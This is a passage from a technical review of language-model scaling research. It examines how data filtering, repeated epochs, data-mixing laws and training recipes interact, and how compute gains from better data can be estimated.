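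Li and colleagues also reported that their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, used 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B to reach about the same average score on 53 tasks. This seems to conflict with their finding, mentioned earlier, that most common web datasets lie within a factor of 3 of one another. Part of the explanation is that the older datasets they compared relied mainly on simple filtering rules, so the differences among those datasets leave out most of the gain from a good classifier.

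Llama 3 8B is also easy to beat on training compute. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 1,900 per parameter, which produces a small model that needs little compute to run but uses training compute inefficiently. According to the Chinchilla law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss on the same kind of text with 5.5 times less compute. Li and colleagues' model was also smaller than ideal, but by the same calculation it used only 2.1 times as much compute as necessary. This difference explains a factor of about 2.6, which leaves about 2.5 for better text and everything else. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the remainder is about 4. These estimates are rough because both models had far more tokens per parameter than most of the runs used to fit the formula, but they are much closer to 3 than the headline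 figure is.

### A strict and a loose filter on one pool

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds quality to the Chinchilla law by changing the data term to B/(D^b × Q^g), where Q is a quality score of at most 1 and g is a fitted constant. In this formula, better text has the same effect as a fixed multiple of ordinary text at every scale, though this can hold only until the better text runs out.

Suppose a loose filter keeps 1 trillion tokens of a pool, and a strict filter keeps the best 100 billion of them. A token of strict text is worth two average tokens of loose text. Each further pass over either dataset is worth 80 percent of the pass before, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. After k passes, the strict text is worth

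200 billion × (1 + 0.8 + ... + 0.8^(k−1)) = 1,000 billion × (1 − 0.8^k)

tokens of new loose text. However long the run, this never exceeds 1 trillion. In the table, each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, repeats included. The last column shows how much more compute a model of the same size would need with the loose filter.

| Training tokens | Compute | Passes over the strict text | Worth of strict text | Worth of loose text | Strict filter's multiplier |
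|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 | 200 billion | 100 billion | 2.0 |
| 400 billion | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 590 billion | 400 billion | 1.5 |
| 850 billion | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 8.5 | 850 billion | 850 billion | 1.0 |
| 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 990 billion | 1,800 billion | 0.5 |

Strictly filtered text stops being the better choice at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If each of its tokens were worth three average tokens instead of two, this point would come at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, after nearly 16 passes through the text. A pool ten times as large would raise it 100-fold, because the run could use ten times as many tokens before repeating the text as often, and the model grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

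A developer can also mix the two. In this example, the loose text outside the strict tenth is worth about 0.89 per token. The fourth pass over the strict text is still worth 1.02 per token, but the fifth is worth only 0.82, so it is better to start adding looser text after four passes, well before the loose filter alone becomes better than the strict filter alone.

### How quickly the best data lose their value

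Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured how the benefit of filtering changes with longer training in models that learn to match images with captions. They started from 128 million image–caption pairs and compared the raw data with a popular filter that keeps the best 10 percent. When models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the raw data gave better results.

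To explain this, they ranked the pairs by quality and trained models on separate bands, each holding a tenth of the pool. For new data, they assumed that

error = a × n^b + d

where n is the number of samples seen and d is the error that remains after unlimited training. The exponent b is negative, and a band whose b is further from zero reduces the error faster. It was about −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. With repetition, b shrinks toward zero:

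b on pass k + 1 = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of passes after which the data are half as useful as they were at first. After about four passes, the best tenth of the data was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was on its first pass.

Goyal and colleagues then combined the fitted curves to predict the best filter for each training budget. For ImageNet accuracy, the predicted best filter kept the top 10 percent of the data for budgets up to about 100 million samples seen, the top 20 percent from there to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. The switches come after about 8 passes over the top 10 percent and 14 over the top 20 percent. Models they trained on the combined bands followed the same pattern.

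The numbers of passes may not apply to language models. An image–caption model learns by comparing each image with many captions, so doubling the dataset gives four times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the switch could therefore come later in a larger pool. They also found that the lower bands lost value fastest, perhaps because they were less varied, so the benefit of adding poor data fades sooner than its low starting value alone would suggest.

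### Repeating strict text or adding looser text

For language models, strict filters have held up better. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb, a loosely filtered dataset, with DCLM-Baseline, a subset about a tenth the size that a classifier had selected from it. At several compute budgets, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than a single pass over RefinedWeb with the same total number of training tokens.

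The harm from repeating data depends partly on weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps the model's parameters small. Fang and colleagues trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and averaged their scores on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. A single pass scored 0.550. Ten passes over a tenth of the text scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much, so doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the loss from repetition. Strict filters leave less text, which long runs must repeat more often. An experiment that uses the same settings for strictly and loosely filtered data will therefore make strict filters look worse in long runs than they would with suitable settings.

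The result has limits, consistent with the worked example. If the strict dataset had too few unique tokens for the size of the model, repeating it was worse than one pass over RefinedWeb. Models with many training tokens per parameter could tolerate more repeats. Fang and colleagues expect that when data are much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

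Ten passes over all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline would provide 38 trillion training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest runs of 2025. At 380 tokens per parameter, the ratio Li and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter model, it is enough for only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The dataset also has fewer than 3.8 trillion tokens of distinct text because it contains near-duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that the share of near-duplicates rose from 33 to 83 percent when they built the dataset from 20 times as many web files. Ten passes over the full dataset would therefore in effect repeat many documents far more than ten times.

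Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, looked for the best mixture instead of a single cutoff. They removed duplicates from a web collection, which left 3.7 trillion tokens, and divided it into six quality bands using the average score of two classifiers. They then predicted performance from the amount of "information" a model gains in training:

information = sum over bands of f × M × log(K) × (1 − e^(−λR/log(K)))

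In each band, f is the value of a token, M is the number of unique tokens used, and R is the average number of passes. K is the total number of training tokens. Because λ grows with model size, larger models learn more from the first pass and less from later ones. In the fit, a token in each band is worth about 40 percent as much as one in the band above.

Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Its predictions of loss were off by 0.15 percent on average for larger models and new mixtures, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. It is less reliable for choosing between similar mixtures. Across 25 new mixtures at one model size, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76.

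The table gives the formula's recommended mixtures for a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens of source text. The size of each band determines the number of passes.

| Training tokens | Best 5 percent of the text | Next 15 percent | Next 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55 percent of the mixture, 6.6 passes | 44 percent, 1.8 passes | under 1 percent |
| 500 billion | 50 percent, 9.9 passes | 49 percent, 3.3 passes | under 1 percent |
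| 800 billion | 44 percent, 14 passes | 43 percent, 4.6 passes | 13 percent, 1.0 pass |
| 1 trillion | 40 percent, 16 passes | 39 percent, 5.2 passes | 21 percent, 2.1 passes |

The formula predicts that the best mixture includes a larger share of lower-quality text as the training run gets longer or the model gets larger. With 300 billion training tokens, the best 5 percent of the text should make up 76 percent of the mixture for a 1.2-billion-parameter model but 55 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even when training uses twice as many tokens as the source contains, the formula leaves out almost all of the bottom 60 percent. The predicted gain from filtering gets smaller but does not disappear.

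### Can large models absorb poor text?

Patel and Han's suggestion that large models can cope with poor text has some experimental support. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) used random samples of Common Crawl to test whether filtering is needed. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for many lengths of time and compared the lowest loss they reached with each dataset, regardless of compute.

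The rules behind RefinedWeb kept 13 percent of a 670-million-token sample, and the full DCLM-Baseline procedure kept 2.1 percent. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute. It eventually gave better results than all five filters tested for models with 330 million parameters or more, but not for the smallest model. The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens. But when Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens, it still produced worse results than the unfiltered text once models were large enough and trained for long enough.

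The researchers also deliberately added junk to the training data. Documents with their words in random order made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but a 330-million-parameter model trained on about 11 billion tokens did better with most amounts of this junk than with none. Such documents still contain some information because they show which words tend to occur together. Strings of made-up words contain no information, and the harm they did shrank as models grew.

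False statements could do more damage than nonsense, since a model cannot easily distinguish them from true ones. Mohri and colleagues used a language model to check web documents related to MMLU questions. In astronomy, it found an average of 2.0 documents supporting the right answer and 0.14 contradicting it. The check was brief and covered only four subjects, but it suggests that most of what filters remove is irrelevant rather than false.

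These results support the claim that large models can learn something from poor text, but they are much weaker evidence that filtering no longer saves compute. Training on a page of spam takes as many operations as training on a good page, so under a fixed compute budget, poor text takes the place of better text even if it does no harm. For this reason, Mohri and colleagues expect filters to remain important wherever compute is the main constraint.

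Unfiltered text also needs much more compute to win when the pool is larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it beat RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample (about 4 × 10^18 FLOP), but needed about ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample (about 6 × 10^20 FLOP). Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would win at around 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest run they cite. In one version of their calculation, this means training a model with about 17 trillion parameters for some 40 passes over the whole pool.

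The estimate extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested, so it could be wrong by a large factor, but it fits the worked example fairly well. If the compute needed rises with the square of the pool's size, the result for 10 billion tokens implies about 3 × 10^29 FLOP for the full pool. In practice, developers today choose between a strict filter and a looser one, and the better option changes at far lower compute.

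Filtering still helps at ordinary amounts of compute. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports training models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens each, using Google's Gemma 3 architecture. Models trained on text selected from three widely used web datasets did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same length. These runs were probably too short to exhaust the selected text, so the result provides little evidence about how well filtering works when data is scarce.

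### The answer depends on the benchmark

Data from Fang and colleagues allow a multiplier to be compared on two tests. They trained models on DCLM-Baseline as released and on a version from which other researchers had removed the remaining near-duplicates, making no more than one pass over either dataset.

| Model and training tokens | Dataset | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | As released | 44.4 | 42.2 |
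| 7 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | Duplicates removed | 43.6 | 29.4 |
| 12 billion parameters, 252 billion tokens | As released | 55.0 | 58.3 |
| 12 billion parameters, 252 billion tokens | Duplicates removed | 53.3 | 56.8 |

The larger run used about 3.3 times as much compute. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute between the two sizes, the version without duplicates would need 1.1 times as much compute to match the smaller model's 44.4 on the 22 tasks, and about 1.75 times as much to match its 42.2 on MMLU. The corresponding data multipliers are about 1.05 and 1.3. The same change to the data looks negligible on the 22 tasks but substantial on MMLU.

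At the larger size, the order reverses. Extending the same lines slightly gives a compute multiplier of about 1.2 on the 22 tasks and 1.1 on MMLU. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, and models of this kind seem to rise above that level suddenly, so a dataset that gets a model past this point with slightly less compute has a large advantage, but only over a narrow range of compute. These multipliers are illustrations, because they come from only two sizes, probably with different training software for each. They still show how a benchmark can make a gain from data seem to fade with scale when little about the data has changed.

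The choice of test also affects how long a strict filter appears to help. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, repeated DCLM-Baseline beat RefinedWeb by more on MMLU than on the 22 tasks, so a developer who cares mainly about MMLU would keep the strict filter for longer runs. Penedo and colleagues found that an early version of FineWeb did worse on HellaSwag than C4, an older and smaller dataset. The C4 rule that helped most on HellaSwag was to drop lines without closing punctuation, which removed about 30 percent of the tokens. Training on complete sentences may be especially helpful for this benchmark, which tests whether a model can choose how a passage continues.

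Measured gains can also depend on whether the metric is loss or benchmark scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that classifier-based filtering improved benchmark scores but did not necessarily lower a model's loss on the high-quality documents that the classifier was trained to recognize.

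## Whether model improvements depend on the data they are tested on

Past progress is easiest to divide between data and models if the gains from each are independent. In that case, an optimizer that saves a third of the compute on old web text should also save a third on newer text. If a model improvement's compute multiplier differs between datasets, the improvement and the data interact, and no single number describes what either contributed.

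If a recipe's multiplier depends on the dataset, the dataset's multiplier also depends on the recipe. Suppose a new recipe has a multiplier of 2 on an old dataset and 3 on a new one, and the new dataset has a multiplier of 4 with the old recipe. Changing the data first and then the recipe gives a total of 4 × 3 = 12. Changing the recipe first gives 2, so the new dataset's multiplier with the new recipe must be 12 / 2 = 6, rather than 4.

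### Adding points and multiplying compute

Patel and Han tested for independence by training each of their seven recipes on each of their seven datasets with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They then fitted a simple formula to the 49 benchmark scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

Under this formula, a recipe adds the same number of points on every dataset. The formula explained 88 percent of the variance in the scores, and Patel and Han concluded that complex interactions were relatively minor.

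The other 12 percent includes both interaction and noise, which Patel and Han could not separate because they ran each combination only once. The true interaction may therefore be smaller. However, the formula has 13 adjustable numbers for 49 scores, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were random. The usual correction for this lowers the 88 percent to 84. The figure also describes the whole grid, whereas the gain from 2019 to 2025 depends on only the four combinations of the oldest and newest versions. The formula could fit those four poorly and still fit the whole grid well. Patel and Han mention one clear case of interaction, in which their version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable when they trained it on the Pile.

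Additive score gains do not guarantee that compute gains multiply, but the compute gains do multiply if the score rises by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose that amount is 5 points, and that at some budget a new recipe adds 3 points, new data add 5, and the two together add 8. The recipe's compute multiplier is then 10^(3/5), or about 4, and the data's is 10. The combined multiplier is 10^(8/5), or about 40, which is their product.

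Suppose instead that the newest recipe on the newest data gains 7 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Its 8-point lead then corresponds to a combined compute gain of 10^(8/7), or about 14, rather than 40, even though the scores at the original budget are the same in both cases.

### A joint gain of 15

Patel and Han's own results have a gap of about this size. Their separate gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from recipes multiply to about 44 times. But when they compared the oldest recipe and dataset with the newest, the joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

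Noise does not easily explain the difference. Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation range for the joint gain is 1.49 to 1.65 times a year, or 11 to 20 times over the whole period. The low ends of their ranges for the separate gains still multiply to about 26 times. They warn, however, that the uncertainty for recipes is larger than their ranges show, because they could tune only a few settings.

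The direct measurement is the better estimate of the total, and it explains even less of the larger historical estimates than a gain of 44 would.

To interpret the gap, one would need to know which dataset they used to compare recipes and which recipe they used to compare datasets. Their description of the method does not specify either. They do mention checking one recipe's loss on FineWeb-Edu, which may mean that they compared the recipes on that dataset. The choice matters because it could reverse the conclusion:

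- If they measured both separate gains against the oldest versions, the new recipe is worth 3.7 on old data but only 15/12, or 1.25, on new data. The two improvements overlap.
- If they measured both gains with the newest versions, the new recipe is worth 3.7 on new data and only 1.25 on old data. The two improvements reinforce each other.
- If they measured one gain with the oldest version and the other with the newest, the two steps lead directly from the oldest pair to the newest. Their product should then equal the joint gain, so interaction could not explain the gap.

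Some of the gap may also come from comparing models at different levels of performance. At 10^19 FLOP, a recipe has to match a higher score when tested on new data than when tested on old data. If the recipe's multiplier changes with compute, the two tests will give different results even if the recipe and the data do not interact at any given score.

### Dividing the gain between data and recipes

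When two improvements interact, each one's share of the total gain depends on which is made first. Shapley values, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers, average each share over the possible orders. The table gives Shapley values calculated from Patel and Han's figures, assuming that they measured the separate gains against the oldest versions.

| Order of changes | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to recipe | Data's share (logarithmic scale) |
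|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92 percent |
| Recipe first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52 percent |
| Shapley average | 7.0 | 2.15 | 72 percent |

The same three measurements could therefore put data's share at almost all of the gain or barely half of it. If Patel and Han measured the separate gains with the newest versions instead, the figures in the first two rows swap and the average stays the same. The average also changes little across the range for the joint gain, from about 75 percent for data if the joint gain is 11 to about 70 percent if it is 20.

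For comparison, data's share was 66 percent under the assumption that the gains were independent. It is therefore more certain that data contributed more than recipes in this experiment than how large the total gain was. The average share of 72 percent is still a poor guide to a particular decision. A developer who already has the newest data needs to know how much the new recipe would help with that data, which could be a factor of 1.25 or 3.7.

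### Model changes can overlap with one another

The gains from separate improvements do not always multiply, even when the data stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues changed one part of a modern transformer at a time and estimated gains of 1.17x from a newer activation function, 1.44x from a newer way of representing word order and 1.87x from a change in normalization. Their "retro" transformer reversed four later changes. Multiplying the separate estimates for those four predicts a gain of 3.55x, but reversing them all at once showed a gain of only 1.33x. With the switch from an LSTM included, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

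They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts were not designed for it. Replacing one part of a modern transformer with an older one may likewise reduce performance by more than the newer part improved it when researchers introduced it. Optimizers may be an example, since Adam saves compute for transformers but most of the leading LSTMs used other optimizers.

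The amount of overlap depends on how one measures the combined gain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Using individual training runs, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the comparison with the LSTM, using individual runs lowers the result from 7.9 to 5.9, which is further from the prediction. The evidence for overlap is therefore stronger for the whole set of changes than for the later improvements to transformers.

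All these models were trained on C4, so the experiment does not show whether any of the gains would differ on other text. But the experiment does give a good reason not to multiply gains that researchers measured separately, which is why Gundlach and colleagues scale down the combined gain from these smaller changes in their reconstruction of progress up to 2023.

### Data can change the best model size

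The best way to divide compute between parameters and tokens may depend on the text. Pandey (2024) tested this in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* by generating six datasets from artificial grammars that ranged from very simple to complex. He measured each dataset's complexity with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive text much more than varied text. He trained models with 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens and fitted the Chinchilla law separately to each dataset.

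The best split of compute between model size and training data moved toward data as the text became harder to compress. According to the fitted exponents, a developer with ten times as much compute should use a model about 3.6 times as large and 2.8 times as many tokens for the simplest dataset. For the most complex dataset, the model should be only 1.6 times as large, with 6.3 times as many tokens. The shift remained when Pandey kept the vocabulary the same size, and largely disappeared when he used different grammars that were about equally compressible.

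The exact exponents are not reliable. Four of the five sets of constants that Pandey lists have a negative value for E, the loss of an ideal predictor, which cannot be negative. One of these values is −1,693. The datasets are also tiny, and real text varies in ways that gzip does not detect.

However, studies of real text have had similar results. Pandey reports that Bi and colleagues, in their 2024 work on DeepSeek LLM, found that the best model size grew faster with compute when the data were cleaner. They suggested that high-quality text is more logical and therefore easier to predict after enough training. The best model size also seems to be somewhat larger for code, which compresses well, than for ordinary text.

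This would make the value of a training method depend on the data. On text that favors larger models, for example, Kaplan's rule would have wasted less compute, so switching to Chinchilla's split would have saved less. Patel and Han searched for the best model size separately for each recipe and dataset, so a poor split for one kind of text should not have distorted their comparison much.

### Does the best mixture depend on the model?

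Developers usually choose a data mixture by testing candidates on small models. This works if the best mixture for a small model is also good for a large one. Researchers have proposed several formulas, often called data mixing laws, to predict the result without trying every mixture.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, predicted a model's loss on each kind of text from the shares in its training set:

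loss on text i = c + k × exp(t1 × r1 + t2 × r2 + ...)

Here r1, r2 and so on are the shares, and the other letters are constants fitted for text i. A negative t1 means that training on the first source lowers the loss on text i. In the fits, most sources had little effect on one another, but training on dialogue helped models predict internet text, and training on symbolic text such as code made them worse at predicting prose.

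The formula applies to one model size and one number of training tokens. To choose a mixture for a larger run, Ye and colleagues first extrapolated the loss for each mixture separately and then fitted the formula to the results. This allows the best mixture to change with scale. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of their chosen mixture performed about as well as one trained for 48 percent more steps on the default mixture, so changing only the proportions gave a compute multiplier of about 1.5.

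Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, tested directly whether the effect of a mixture changes with scale. Their "additive" law inserts a term for the mixture into the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + 1/(c1 × h1^g1 + c2 × h2^g2 + ...) + A/N^a + B/D^b

The shares h1, h2 and so on appear only in the second term. A better mixture therefore lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size and training length, and the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the "joint" law, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

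A fixed drop in loss corresponds to a larger compute multiplier at larger scales, because extra compute reduces the loss more slowly when it is already low. Suppose a better mixture lowers the loss by 0.05 at every scale. According to the Chinchilla law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a developer using the old mixture would need 1.3 times as much compute to match it at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8 times as much at 10^21 and 4.4 times as much at 10^23. Model gains can still be independent of the mixture under the additive law. For example, an innovation that makes each parameter count as two would have a multiplier of 2 on every mixture.

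Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The joint law had a slightly lower average error, 1.30 percent compared with 1.39 for the additive law, but only because of Wikipedia, where its error was 2.09 percent and the additive law's was 4.45. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven kinds of text, and without Wikipedia its average error would be about 0.9 percent, compared with 1.2 for the joint law.

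They also tried letting the exponents depend on the mixture, as Pandey's results suggest. This only reduced the average error on text to 1.21 percent. In experiments with images and text, the joint law predicted that larger models should be trained on a greater share of text, but the mixtures chosen with each law performed about equally well. At these scales, any interaction between the mixture and model size seems to have been small for most kinds of text.

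RegMix, another method for choosing mixtures, also assumes that the ranking of mixtures in small models mostly carries over to large ones, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) instead proposes a law that takes model capacity into account. It reports that the law's mixtures beat those of competing methods on benchmarks, including in a model with 55 billion parameters. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that another formula chose better mixtures than both Ye's law and the additive law in four experiments. But quite different mixtures can give similar results, so success at choosing a good one is weak evidence about whether the best mixture depends on the model.

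Scale affects the best data mixture more when one source is scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained models on a limited amount of German text mixed with as much English text as they needed. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German was 9.5 percent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million.

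Much of this difference probably comes from the length of training. Sedova and colleagues trained their models on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger model saw over five times as many tokens. By the end of training, either share would repeat the German text about 20 times. Larger models also began to overfit after fewer repetitions, so model size had its own effect. Shukor and colleagues would not have seen either effect, because they assumed an unlimited supply of every kind of text.

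These laws describe how data interact with model size, and the researchers did not use them to compare old recipes with new ones. They are relevant to recipes if a better recipe works like a larger model, as it does in estimates based on "effective parameters". A new recipe could then change the best mixture, and a developer who kept the old mixture would not get the recipe's full benefit.

### When neither part works alone

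Some improvements depend on each other completely. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming needs both tasks with checkable answers and a method that can learn from them. One argument is that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more, because neither is useful for training without the other.

Suppose neither the tasks nor the method gives any gain alone, but together they give the same gain as 10 times the compute. Whichever is added second gets credit for the whole gain. The Shapley average gives each a factor of about 3.2, but this equal split comes from the averaging rule and would be the same whether the tasks or the method took more work to produce.

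The line between data and algorithms is also unclear when a model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing Go, learned from games it played against itself. Those games were training data, but a better learning algorithm produced them. One could credit the improvement to either the data or the algorithm, and a comparison that keeps the data fixed would leave out much of what the algorithm does.

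The argument is strongest for post-training. Even there, "useless" may be too strong, because worked solutions to the tasks could have served as ordinary training text before the newer methods existed. In pretraining, researchers can usually use old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text, so they can test all four combinations of recipe and text and measure how much each change adds with and without the other.

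### A proposed experiment with old and new versions

A project proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, describes an experiment to find out how much of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues came from better data. The researchers would train old and new algorithms and architectures on old and new data, then use Shapley values to divide the reduction in compute among these three factors.

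The proposal also includes tests that change only the data. One would compare raw, deduplicated, filtered and curated web text at several scales, with the same architecture, tokenizer, optimizer and settings. Another would use a single recipe to train models on datasets from each year from 2014 to 2026. A third would generate text with models of different abilities and measure how well other models learn from it. The description gives no results. It argues that if data alone account for a large gain, plans to slow AI development should put more emphasis on controlling data.

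Keeping every setting the same makes the effect of data easier to isolate, but it could disadvantage datasets that need a different model size or learning rate. Researchers comparing old and new versions would also need repeated runs and a common target score to distinguish an interaction from noise and from differences in scale.

The choice of "old" algorithm matters most. If the researchers used GPT-2's recipe, they would largely repeat Patel and Han's experiment. With an LSTM, they could test whether the transformer's advantage depends on the text, which neither Patel and Han nor Gundlach and colleagues examined.

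## What repeated data are worth

Several of the estimates above depend on how much a model gains from training on the same text again. Gundlach's figure for the quality of newer text depends on what GPT-2 gained from its later passes through an old dataset. A strict filter also loses its advantage once a developer repeats the filtered text too often. Researchers have measured the value of repeated text and fitted formulas that predict when another epoch (a full pass through the training data) will stop helping.

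### A formula with diminishing returns

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, for up to 1,500 epochs and up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on 178 billion tokens. One trained only on new text, and the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's validation loss was only 0.5 percent higher. A separate test on 19 language tasks also showed no significant drop in performance up to about four epochs.

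To include repetition in the Chinchilla law, they replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With this value, each epoch is worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

| Epochs | Effective data | Average worth of a repeated token | Worth of a token in the last epoch |
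|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.5 × U | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 × U | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16 × U | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

A developer with 100 billion unique tokens would get the equivalent of 372 billion new tokens from four epochs of training. Training the same model for forty epochs would take ten times as much compute but give the equivalent of only 1.49 trillion new tokens, and no amount of repetition would raise that above 1.6 trillion.

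The penalty for training for four epochs looks larger when measured in data rather than loss. Under the Chinchilla law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an 8.7-billion-parameter model's loss would also rise by 0.5 percent if it trained on about 16 percent fewer new tokens. The effective-data formula gives a shortfall of 7 percent. By either estimate, four epochs provide most of the benefit of four times as much new text.

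Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower performance on natural-language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset by adding code and training on it for four epochs, which gives eight times as many training tokens as one epoch of the original text.

The formula's predicted loss levels off as R grows but never rises, because effective data always increase with R and more effective data always mean a lower loss. In the experiments, however, the loss did rise. When the researchers trained models for 44 epochs, for example, it began to rise midway through training and ended well above the prediction. They left this rise out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports the same rise after too many repeats, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

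### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens at full value but add a penalty for overfitting:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, R is again the number of extra epochs, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with every extra epoch, and grows faster when the model is large or the dataset is small. A large model can more easily memorize a small dataset, including details that don't help it predict other text.

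They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. In their main experiment, the runs with repeated data had at most about 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens. With P at 0.023, the formula explained 95 percent of the variance in these runs' losses. The effective-data formula explained only 58 percent, even after they refitted it to the same runs. On Muennighoff and colleagues' own results, the penalty explained 94 percent of the variance, compared with 84 to 87 percent for the older formulas.

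The new formula gives a best number of epochs for each model and dataset. Each further epoch lowers the data term by less than the one before but raises the penalty by a constant amount, P × N/U. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out. With 400 million unique tokens and the fitted constants, this happens after about 18 epochs for a model with 125 million parameters, 11 for 250 million and 7 for 500 million. A more flexible version of the penalty, with four fitted constants, gives about 14, 9 and 6.

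Lovelace and colleagues then tested each formula by training the model it predicted would perform best for a given amount of unique text and compute. The version of Chinchilla in this comparison treats repeated tokens as new.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 280 million parameters, 12 epochs: perplexity 25.31 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
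| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 FLOP | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs: perplexity 18.95 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 FLOP | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs: perplexity 20.44 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

Larger models trained for fewer epochs did better in all three comparisons. With 500 million unique tokens, a developer following either of the older formulas would have made the model worse by doubling the compute.

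However, the comparison may favor larger models. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that keeping training settings fixed across scales, as Lovelace and colleagues did, leads to poor recommendations. For example, they used one learning rate for every model, but smaller models usually work best with a higher rate. Stronger weight decay also reduces the penalty considerably, so the best number of epochs depends on the model recipe as well as the amounts of data and compute.

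The result also contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to put most additional compute into more epochs instead of a larger model. They had tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law called for reached a lower loss. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to other researchers' runs. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variance in their single-epoch results, and refitting them raised this to 99 percent. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also favors larger models and fewer epochs. The smaller model did perform better in the earlier test, but this may be because the original constants had made the Chinchilla model too large.

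Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a different formula:

loss = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

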